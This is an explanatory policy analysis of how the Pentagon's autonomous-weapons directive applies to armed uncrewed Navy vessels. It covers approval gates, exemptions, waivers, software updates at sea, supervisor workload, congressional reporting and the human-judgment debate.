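Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. These approvals suit a weapon that the department designs, tests and then issues to its forces. Uncrewed vessels often don't follow that sequence. The Navy can buy a boat that a company has already designed, fire missiles from a test ship years before ordering a warship, and change a vessel's software while it is at sea.

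### The 2023 flow chart

The Department of Defense added a flow chart to the directive in 2023 to help program offices determine whether a weapon needs the senior review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the chart and a new working group turned a vague process into a procedure people could follow. But the chart shortens some clauses, so a program office still has to check its answers against the full text. For example, the chart omits the word "local" from the exemption for defending crewed ships.

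### Case F: a missile vessel with a wartime search mode

The Navy proposes a new uncrewed vessel with anti-ship missiles and an automatic gun. A destroyer's crew normally chooses the missiles' targets, but a wartime setting lets software attack any warship of a listed type within a set area.

Under the chart's first question, a system needs no senior review if an earlier one covers it or if the Navy intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. This vessel meets neither condition, because it is new and has the wartime setting. If the Navy removed that setting, the missiles would need no senior review.

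The next two questions concern supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The gun qualifies under the second when it protects the vessel. The missiles qualify under neither, because their purpose is to hunt enemy warships. The last question is whether the weapon applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a jammer does. The missiles do not, so they need the review.

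The chart has no box for a vessel with several weapons. The Navy should apply the chart to each weapon separately. Otherwise, a gun's exemption could appear to cover missiles on the same vessel.

The Navy then sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. All three officials must approve, and the directive sets no deadline for their decision. If any of them refuses, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." If they all approve, the Navy may begin formal development, but it must go through the chart again before fielding the vessel.

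### Who approves at each gate

Under the 2012 version, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided at both approval stages. The department split the acquisition and technology office in two in 2018, and under the 2023 version the head of each new office decides at only one stage.

The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must now approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Department of the Navy has to persuade all four officials, who are outside its chain of command.

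The current directive keeps the two-stage review from the 2012 version but requires it only for autonomous systems. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer describes the review as applying to certain autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which is closer to the 2012 wording.

### What the officials must verify

The first gate is mostly about design and plans, and the second is mostly about evidence.

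| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that equipment, procedures and training allow it |
| Time and area of attack | The system is designed to stay within the intended limits, or else stop or get operator input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
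| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
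| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The size of the search area and the danger to merchant traffic matter a great deal for a vessel that searches for targets by ship type. Officials must check both at the first review, when the vessel is still a design, but the list for the second review does not specifically require them to reconsider either. The directive's general rules still require the finished vessel to stay within its limits, and testers should check whether it does.

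The reprogramming check is harder to pass for a ship than for a missile in a warehouse. Engineers might be able to correct a fault in a day, but the ship that needs the fix may be weeks from port or keeping radio silence. "Sufficient rapidity" should therefore include the time needed to deliver and install the fix.

Some of the offices that support these checks are short of staff or face budget cuts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as reported in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. That office does not approve weapons, but the officials who do must assess each AI-equipped weapon against the department's responsible-AI strategy. The Pentagon's latest budget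 request would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### The working group and the paperwork for exemptions

The three approvers rely on the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The Under Secretary for Policy assigns the group's chair. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the department's AI office, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff, including its legal office. All must be government employees or active-duty service members, so a shipbuilder's engineers cannot be members.

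The Navy has no seat of its own on the group, but it can ask the group what problems the approvers are likely to raise. The group only advises, and the directive does not require programs to consult it. A program that wrongly concludes its vessel doesn't need senior approval may never come to the group's attention.

The main safeguard against that is the requirement to document exemptions, which applies to every purchasing route. For a remote magazine vessel, the document would have to state that crews will select every target and that the vessel has no autonomous mode.

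The directive does not specify who signs this document or require the program to send it to the three approvers. An official who doubts that a vessel is exempt could ask for the document, but only after learning that the vessel exists and that the program has claimed an exemption. The Navy could, with little effort, reduce the risk that a mistaken claim goes unnoticed by sending the working group a copy for every armed vessel.

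### When formal development begins

For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology-maturation phase. The 2012 version used the terms "formal development" and "fielding" without defining either.

Neither starting point suits a boat like Corsair, because a company that sells a finished boat has done most of the design work before the Navy becomes a customer. The 2023 version requires both reviews if the department will develop a weapon "and then" field it, which implies that a weapon bought complete needs only the second. But if the Navy buys a boat and then pays for software that lets the boat choose targets, the combination is a new weapon under development and should go through the first review as well.

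Fast prototype programs have a similar problem. The definition of fielding expressly covers them and "middle tier" acquisitions, which skip much of the usual process, but the definition of formal development mentions neither. A prototype program with no Milestone B and no standard design review could therefore reach the review before fielding without having passed the one before formal development. By then the Navy may have bought hulls and trained crews, and a refusal would be much more expensive.

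A program office can avoid this by treating formal development as starting when it commits to a particular design. That is not the literal definition, but it fits the purpose of an early review. The Modular Attack Surface Craft may raise the question of when formal development starts, because the Navy sought prototypes from industry for it. If the Navy later adds a container of missiles that choose their own targets, the first review would be most useful before the Navy commits to the container and its software, whatever stage the hull has reached.

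### What triggers a review

The need for senior approval is clearest when an autonomous weapon system is new and no senior review has covered it. A converted weapon counts as new. If the Navy has operated a missile vessel for five years with officers choosing every target and then installs software that can choose targets itself, the result is a new autonomous weapon system, even though the hull, launcher and missiles are old.

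A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they "fall outside the scope" of the earlier approval. A program could therefore rewrite much of its code without a new review if the approval allowed for that. Adding even one target type could require a new review if the approval listed the permitted types.

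The wording of the first approval determines how much freedom the Navy has to make changes later. An approval for "anti-ship missions" would be too vague to limit much. One that named ship types, sea areas, traffic density and a maximum error rate would give engineers a standard for judging each change.

### Case G: a software update at sea

The Navy has fielded the vessel from Case F after both approvals. The approvals cover attacks on four named types of warship in the open ocean. The vessel is on patrol when the Navy considers sending it an update.

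| Proposed change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| A correction to the engine controls | No |
| Recognition software retrained on better images of the same four types | Probably not, if its behavior stays within what the officials approved |
| A fifth type of warship added to the target list | Probably, because the approval named four |
| A new method of choosing targets from radio emissions instead of images | Probably, because the algorithm and the likely countermeasures both differ |
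| Permission to hunt in a crowded strait | Probably, if a modified version is intended for the strait |

The directive does not define "substantially", so the program office first judges whether an update falls within an earlier approval. The documentation duty does not clearly cover that judgment, because it applies to the listed exemptions. If the office wrongly decides that an update is minor, the three officials may never hear of it.

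Small updates can also add up, so after ten rounds of retraining the vessel may behave quite differently from the version that officials approved. The directive compares a modified system with the one "previously approved", so the program should compare the tenth update with that version, not with the ninth update. The same would apply to software that kept learning from its own sensor data at sea, though the Navy might not notice the change in time to make the comparison.

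If an update needs a new review, the directive calls for approval before formal development and again before fielding. A two-week software update has no Milestone B, so the Navy might ask for both approvals together. The Navy should have both before it activates the update, because the vessel is already on patrol and the new version would enter operational use immediately.

Senior officials want engineers to reprogram the weapon quickly to fix unintended behavior, but a fix that substantially changes the targeting algorithm would need their approval first. The Navy could shut off the affected mode while it waits, since trained operators must be able to deactivate system functions. It could also ask in advance for an approval broad enough to cover foreseeable fixes.

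Updates that need no new approval may still need tests. After the first round of operational testing, engineers must check that an update has not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating state", a condition the system can be in, such as searching without a link. The director of operational testing can order further tests of that state, or of the whole system if the update changes how the vessel moves between states.

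If the software stays the same, sending the vessel to the strait may not require a new senior review. The trigger covers "modified versions" of a weapon, and a vessel that only receives new sailing orders is arguably not a modified version. The vessel is also not modified if an enemy starts disguising warships as freighters. This gap is narrowed by the requirement that combatant commanders use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval. An approval limited to the open ocean would not allow a commander to send the vessel to hunt in the strait. The required monitoring should also detect the use of disguised warships, but this would lead first to more testing and not necessarily to a new senior review.

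Commanders may not use or modify a weapon beyond its approval, even in wartime. A combatant commander cannot formally request a waiver and would have to persuade one of the four senior officials to request one.

### Missile trials

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, or putting it to that use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", so a trial does not need the second approval. An early experiment may not need the first either, since it can take place before formal development begins. The Navy could build a demonstration boat that chooses its own targets and fire its weapons on a test range before any senior official had reviewed it. The directive's general rules on design, testing and operator controls would still apply.

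Ranger launched an SM-6 missile while the 2012 version of the directive was in force. The Defense Department released a video of the launch in September 2021, with a caption that identified the missile, the modular launcher and the ship but not the person or ship that gave the command to fire. The test showed that a containerized missile could be launched from such a vessel, but not who would choose a target in combat, so the video is not enough to determine whether a warship based on Ranger would be semi-autonomous.

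In Digital Talon, an October 2023 exercise, the Devil Ray speedboat fired at target boats in waters around the Arabian Peninsula. According to the Navy's announcement, a human operator ashore made the engagement decisions. If the operator picked each target boat, the firings were semi-autonomous under the 2023 version of the directive. They would not have needed senior approval even in a real attack, provided that the system had no mode intended for autonomous operation.

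### When a prototype becomes a fielded weapon

Calling a vessel a prototype does not exempt it from the second approval, which is required before fielding. The definition of fielding depends on whether the vessel is available for real operations. It applies "regardless of the acquisition approach" and includes prototyping efforts.

Suppose a prototype boat with an autonomous attack mode joins a destroyer in the Gulf. If it carries munitions only for a scheduled shot at a target barge, and the destroyer's crew keeps them disabled the rest of the time, it is still in a test. If its orders let it attack hostile boats during a patrol, the Navy has made it available for operational use, even if it never fires and even if engineers aboard the destroyer are collecting data. The same distinction would apply to an armed deployment in 2025 or 2026, whatever the Navy's budget documents called the boat.

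If an enemy attacked during an experiment in dangerous waters and the destroyer's captain switched on the prototype's autonomous mode to strike back, the boat would be in operational use from that moment. The directive has no general exception for a captain who has an unapproved weapon at hand, though a purely defensive use might fall under one of the listed exemptions. The Navy should either get approval or disable the mode before the boat sails.

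The difference between a trial and fielding matters much less for a semi-autonomous boat, which needs no senior approval at either stage.

### The public record

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop. The military already had autonomous weapons, but Phalanx and Aegis fit the exemption for defending crewed ships. The statement means that the department had placed every other weapon, including the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, outside the review. The widespread belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons may also have discouraged programs from proposing any.

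Officials became more guarded after the 2023 reissue. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" and was applying the new version's rigor, but said the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon was under review, though the remark could also refer to early consultations. The department otherwise refused to discuss particular weapons and did not say why.

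Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about specific weapons and the review. Neither article identifies an uncrewed surface vessel that has gone through the review. This could be because the Navy classified every armed vessel as semi-autonomous, relied on the defensive exemptions, or obtained an approval in secret.

The department could name an approved weapon without revealing its algorithms or target list. In 2019 it said publicly that there had been no reviews, so it could presumably publish a later total without endangering anyone.

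### Waivers for urgent need

The directive lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" but does not define that term. Any one of the four approving officials may request a waiver, so an official who favors a vessel could ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass colleagues who oppose it.

A waiver can remove the two approvals and the list of matters that the officials must verify, but the rest of the directive still applies. The vessel must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and the Navy must test it and train its operators.

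The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the requirements that the Deputy Secretary could waive. The 2023 version drops that exception, so the Deputy Secretary can now waive the legal reviews at both approval stages. But a separate paragraph requires the Navy to conduct a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that it intends to acquire or modify, and the waiver clause does not cover that paragraph. The better reading is that, after a waiver, the Navy's lawyers must still review the vessel, but the three officials do not have to confirm that they have.

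The directive also sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. An emergency waiver for ten drone boats could remain in effect after the emergency ends, and the Navy might then buy a hundred more. A careful Deputy Secretary would limit the waiver to a set number of boats, a defined area and an end date.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has not given itself a vote on individual weapons, but it has used three successive annual defense acts to learn more about the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace the sequence:

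| Defense act | What the Pentagon must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 | A written notice of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

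All three go to the congressional defense committees. The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex, so it is the most likely of the three to bring an armed vessel to public attention. But the law does not require the committees or the Pentagon to publish it. A vessel could also fight and sink within the thirty days, before Congress learns that the Pentagon waived its review.

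The briefing requirement will apply to the overdue revision of the directive. Even if the department kept the new text from the public, it would have to explain the changes to the committees within a month.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. The annual reports might also omit waivers from earlier years. They suggest requiring a notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers that have no end date. These reports would still not cover semi-autonomous vessels, so Congress could receive every required document without learning how the Navy had justified classifying a vessel as semi-autonomous.

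### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's text for the next defense act would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets. If Congress enacted this text, the Secretary of Defense could no longer abolish the review by rewriting the directive.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's waiver power, which might not survive a statutory review requirement. If Congress wants to keep emergency waivers for vessels needed in wartime, it would do better to write a time-limited waiver into the act than to leave Pentagon lawyers to infer one.

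The House committee's version is less detailed. It would require the department to update its policy within a year of enactment and include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. For a missile vessel that several ships and headquarters can control, the Navy would have to decide who is responsible at each stage of an attack.

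The House passed its bill on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to move toward debate on its own version. Congress had enacted neither bill as of July 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). POGO (2026), a watchdog group, later described the legislation as "almost done". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, cites the policy bill by its Senate number rather than as a public law, which suggests that it was still unfinished at the time. The provisions on autonomous weapons could change or disappear before a final vote, so a program office planning an armed vessel should treat them as proposals and follow the 2023 directive and the three reporting laws already in force.

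## What appropriate human judgment requires of a vessel

The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon system to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement still applies when the Navy avoids senior review by having crews select every target or by using an automatic gun only to defend the vessel.

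The standard is about design, so a vessel can meet it even if an officer later uses it badly. Other clauses require anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may fire. If the vessel uses AI, the department's ethical principles also commit department personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". A crew that approved every proposed target without looking could therefore violate the policy even if the equipment was well designed.

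### The "human in the loop" that the policy never required

Senior officers have misread this standard. CSIS cites Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office. In February 2021 he said that existing policy required a human to be "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", but it had no such rule. His office developed a kind of weapon that the directive partly exempted from senior review, so the mistake could have led it to rule out automation that the policy allowed.

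CSIS also cites General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. In April 2021 he said he drew the line at lethal attacks on people without a human in the decision, and he thought this was "well within our current policies". Murray may have meant only that his own line was compatible with the policy, which would be correct. But Breaking Defense wrongly reported that official Pentagon policy required a human in such decisions.

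A Navy program office that made Pelini's mistake might insist that a sailor approve each shot from a gun that has 22 seconds to stop a missile. The policy requires human judgment even though it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the standard as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon. In a paper on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a weapon may operate on its own once deployed if a person first weighed the conditions and chose to deploy it.

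### How much judgment is "appropriate"

The directive does not define "appropriate". The fullest official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper predates the 2023 directive, but the wording of the human-judgment standard has not changed.

The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, settings and even functions of one weapon. A vessel's automatic gun and its anti-ship missiles may therefore need different levels. The paper says that less human involvement may be more appropriate for Phalanx, Aegis and the Army's Patriot, because the machine can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

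The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve its recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can improve judgment by relieving the operator of routine tasks. A sailor who no longer has to steer a vessel, for example, has more time to work out whether an approaching boat is hostile.

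Human judgment can come well before a weapon fires. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, selecting and engaging targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The operator cannot have judged those targets individually, and must instead have judged the mission, the area and the software's criteria.

The 2018 paper gives two examples of how that might work. A commander could confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery can lawfully fire on such an area. Or the weapon could attack only things with a distinctive military signature, such as the signal of an enemy radar.

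The first example applies poorly at sea. An enemy naval base may be a military objective, but a strait is not, and merchant ships keep passing through it. A ship travelling at 15 knots crosses a 30-mile stretch in two hours, so the traffic an officer assessed before launch may have been entirely replaced two hours later. The second example works better, as long as the signature is military. Warships often carry navigation radars like those on merchant ships, so a navigation radar signal alone would not be enough to identify a warship.

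A judgment that was correct when made can also become wrong before the vessel attacks. According to the 2018 paper, an attack on an authorized target may be an unintended engagement if the facts change significantly after the authorization, such as when the two sides negotiate a cease-fire. A vessel that received its orders before a cease-fire and then lost contact could carry out such an attack.

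### The standard as a list of duties

A program office can test "appropriate judgment" only indirectly, through the features that make it possible. The directive covers most of these features in its clauses on design, training and testing.

The limits on time and area come first, because they keep the attack within the circumstances the officer considered. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints." For a vessel, these could include visibility, wave height and the number of civilian ships nearby. If the Navy has tested the cameras only in calm, clear weather, the software should not keep selecting targets in fog.

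The interface must give "transparent feedback on system status" and be easy for trained operators to understand. It should clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. This is very important on a vessel with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, because if a sailor does nothing, the vessel holds its fire in semi-autonomous mode but may attack in autonomous mode. The screen should also show which targets the sailor has selected, how much time remains for the attack and how old the vessel's latest report is, since a three-minute-old picture can look just like a live one.

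Operators also need clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. For a vessel with several weapons, that should mean separate controls, so that a sailor can turn off the anti-ship missiles without leaving the vessel undefended. The directive requires a way to stop engagements only for operator-supervised weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) interprets the standard as requiring that people always be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. That is a sensible aim for most vessels, but it goes beyond the text.

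Training has to cover what the software cannot do and how an enemy might deceive it. Commanders need this training too, because an officer who doesn't know that the recognition software confuses two types of ship cannot judge where to send the vessel. Sailors who supervise for weeks and rarely choose a target may also lose skill. A provision from Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton in the Senate's draft defense bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association.

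Finally, the Navy must test the whole system under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. For example, two vessels might each treat the other's evasive turn as a threat and keep reacting to each other. The tests should also use ordinary sailors, each supervising as many vessels as they would in service, because a sailor who performs well with one vessel may not manage eight.

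### Case H: one supervisor and several armed vessels

A sailor on a destroyer supervises several uncrewed vessels with automatic guns in a crowded strait. The following figures are assumptions, not measurements:

- Each vessel's software flags 12 approaching boats an hour as possible attackers.
- The sailor needs 30 seconds to check each boat and decide.
- If the sailor has not decided within a minute, the software acts on its own assessment.

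Each vessel takes up 12 × 30 = 360 seconds of the sailor's hour, or 10 percent. If *b* is the share of time the sailor is busy, then *b* is 0.1 times the number of vessels. Suppose also that alerts arrive at random and the sailor handles them in order. Standard queueing theory then gives

average wait = 30 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) seconds

share of alerts decided too late = 1 − (1 − *b*) × e^*b*

The second formula holds here because the one-minute deadline is exactly twice the decision time.

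| Vessels | Share of time busy | Average wait before the sailor looks | Alerts not decided within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4 seconds | 2% |
| 4 | 40% | 10 seconds | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 60 seconds | 55% |
| 9 | 90% | 135 seconds | 75% |

Going from four vessels to eight doubles the sailor's work but raises the share of late decisions from 10 to 55 percent. With eight vessels, the software would make the decision on about 53 boats an hour by itself, even though the sailor appears to have a fifth of the hour free. With ten, the sailor has no free time and the queue of decisions keeps growing.

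A real attack would be worse because the alerts would arrive at the same time. If eight vessels each flagged three boats at once, the sailor would need 12 minutes to check all 24. A boat making 40 knots travels eight nautical miles in that time. To finish within a minute, the sailor would have to judge one boat every 2.5 seconds, and would probably just accept what the software proposed.

The effect of overloading a sailor depends on the weapon's class. Semi-autonomous guns do not fire until the sailor acts, so the Navy may lose a vessel because of the delay, whereas operator-supervised guns may fire on a fishing boat that nobody has checked.

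The directive sets neither a maximum number of vessels per supervisor nor a minimum time per decision. But the guns would be hard to call operator-supervised if more than half of the alerts went unchecked. The Navy could add a second sailor, so that each supervised four vessels, as in the four-vessel row of the table. It could also make the guns hold fire against boats whenever the queue of alerts grew too long, while still letting them shoot at incoming missiles.

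### People supervising automated weapons

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard.

Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The battery checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry listed the system's broad classification criteria, the crew's training and the battery's lack of contact with other units among the contributing factors. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that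 Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving them more involvement and control.

The 2018 US paper draws a narrower lesson from studies of the Patriot accidents. It says that such failures can often result from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent them. This is true, but it understates the machine's part. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire using a screen that labeled the friendly aircraft as a missile. A vessel's interface should therefore show the evidence behind a label, such as speed, heading and the software's confidence, so that a sailor has some basis for doubting the label.

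More recent evidence comes from Gaza. The Lieber Institute commentary cites accounts that Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10 percent. These figures don't transfer to ships, because Lavender selected people on land and, as the commentary acknowledges, Israeli rules differed markedly from American doctrine. But a vessel's operators would face the same workload problem if its system proposed targets faster than they could check them. They would have to approve targets without checking them or fall behind.

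People also make mistakes without automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorized fire on a location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm it as an enemy position. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it decide whom to kill in close ground combat.

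Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean. That supports using a search mode far from shipping lanes, but a strait full of fishing boats is closer to the city street he describes as the hardest case.

Pressure to approve targets quickly is likely to grow. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In June, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and expected AI to have a more important role in future. The headline says that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, a much stronger claim than the one in Life.ru's own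 summary of the Bloomberg story. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight but does not amend the directive, so the human-judgment standard would still apply to a vessel that received its targets through the new process.

### Whether the Pentagon can check

The directive requires realistic testing no matter how the Navy buys the vessel. It also assigns the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the standards, but the director's office has shrunk.

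GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered cuts, and 30 a month later. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. The naval group fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8. The list of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though staff cuts were not the only reason.

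Remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could use the "middle tier" purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. The Navy could use that route to buy an armed vessel as a fast prototype. It would still have to test the vessel under the directive, but fewer outsiders could notice if the tests were poor.

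A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. Since August 2025, the office in charge of the policy has answered to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. That under secretary is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons before formal development.

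GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

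Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. NPR does not identify any of them as an armed vessel. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction.

For weapons, though, the directive makes some of this guidance mandatory, including monitoring. If the official in charge of an armed vessel did not know whether anyone would monitor it, that would be a gap in compliance as well as a departure from good practice.

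The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify the roles in its Responsible AI forum and address staff shortages, but had not carried them out by October 22. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

GAO has also made 13 recommendations on weapon-testing policy, including that programs seek continuing input from the people who will use a weapon. According to GAO, the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. User input would especially help with the vessel's interface, since sailors can spot a confusing screen long before a formal operational test.

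### The demand for "meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the UN talks that people should exercise this control at the time of attack rather than long before it. Its example is the proportionality rule in the law of war, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone has to make that comparison for the specific attack, in conditions that may change quickly. It added that the value of preset limits depends on their quality, and that a kill switch is meaningful only if the operator has time to use it.

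The United States replies that control is a means rather than an end. In the 2018 paper, it argues that the law of war regulates what a weapon does to people and objects, not how an operator controls it, and that control systems vary too much between weapons for a common standard. It also argues that automation can increase control over the effects of an attack, as when a guided missile hits a target that an unguided one would miss. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the talks, likewise says that the law of war does not require "human control" as such. According to the 2018 paper, commanders remain accountable for their decisions to use force because machines are not "intervening moral agents".

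Supporters of "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" agree on more than those terms suggest. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies three main forms of control in the debate: limits on the weapon, limits on where forces use it, and human interaction with it during use. The directive includes some version of each. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), from the British campaign group Article 36, considers using national weapon reviews to help implement meaningful human control. The United States also favors national reviews, but wants them to apply existing law.

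The negotiating text has moved toward the American position on flexibility. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft before the UN expert group, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so the required level could vary. At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard based on either this wording or meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

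The choice between "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" would make little difference for some vessels. When a destroyer's crew picks a frigate and a missile reaches it within minutes, a person has judged the specific attack shortly before it happens, which should satisfy the directive and probably most advocates of meaningful control. A munition that searches for hours for any ship of a given type could also satisfy the directive if officers had carefully chosen the area, time and ship type. But it would fail the Human Rights Watch test because nobody would weigh the civilian harm when it attacked.

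The American argument is strongest for a gun defending against missiles, where waiting for a person could make the defense useless. It is weaker for a long search because, if a link is available, the attacker usually has time to consult a person. The flexible standard also sets no minimum level of judgment. The 2018 paper gives the example of an operator who presses a button reflexively and so exercises almost no judgment, but it does not address whether a weapon that depends on such an operator would fail the directive's test.

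Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write into law design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute commentary suggests adding safeguards to the current standard, including minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. The Pentagon could add such safeguards for vessels without adopting a single rule for all weapons. It could require each program to state how many vessels one person may supervise and how long that person needs for each decision, and to prove both figures in tests with ordinary crews.

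## What the Navy has said about who releases weapons

The Navy could commit to more than the directive requires, for example by promising that an officer will order every missile launch from an uncrewed vessel. Its main public statements on these vessels, from the fiscal 2020 budget request to testimony in April 2026, contain no such commitment. They describe how people will operate or direct the vessels, but rarely who will choose a target or give the order to fire.

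### What a promise would have to cover

A vessel's class under the directive depends on who selects the target, not who orders the launch, so a promise about weapons release would not necessarily determine it.

Much therefore depends on how the Navy words its promise. Here is what four possible promises would permit in three of the earlier cases:

| Promise | Missile fired at a frigate the crew chose (Case A) | Munitions that search for a type of ship (Case C) | Automatic gun defending the vessel (Case D) |
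|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders every launch or burst of fire | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
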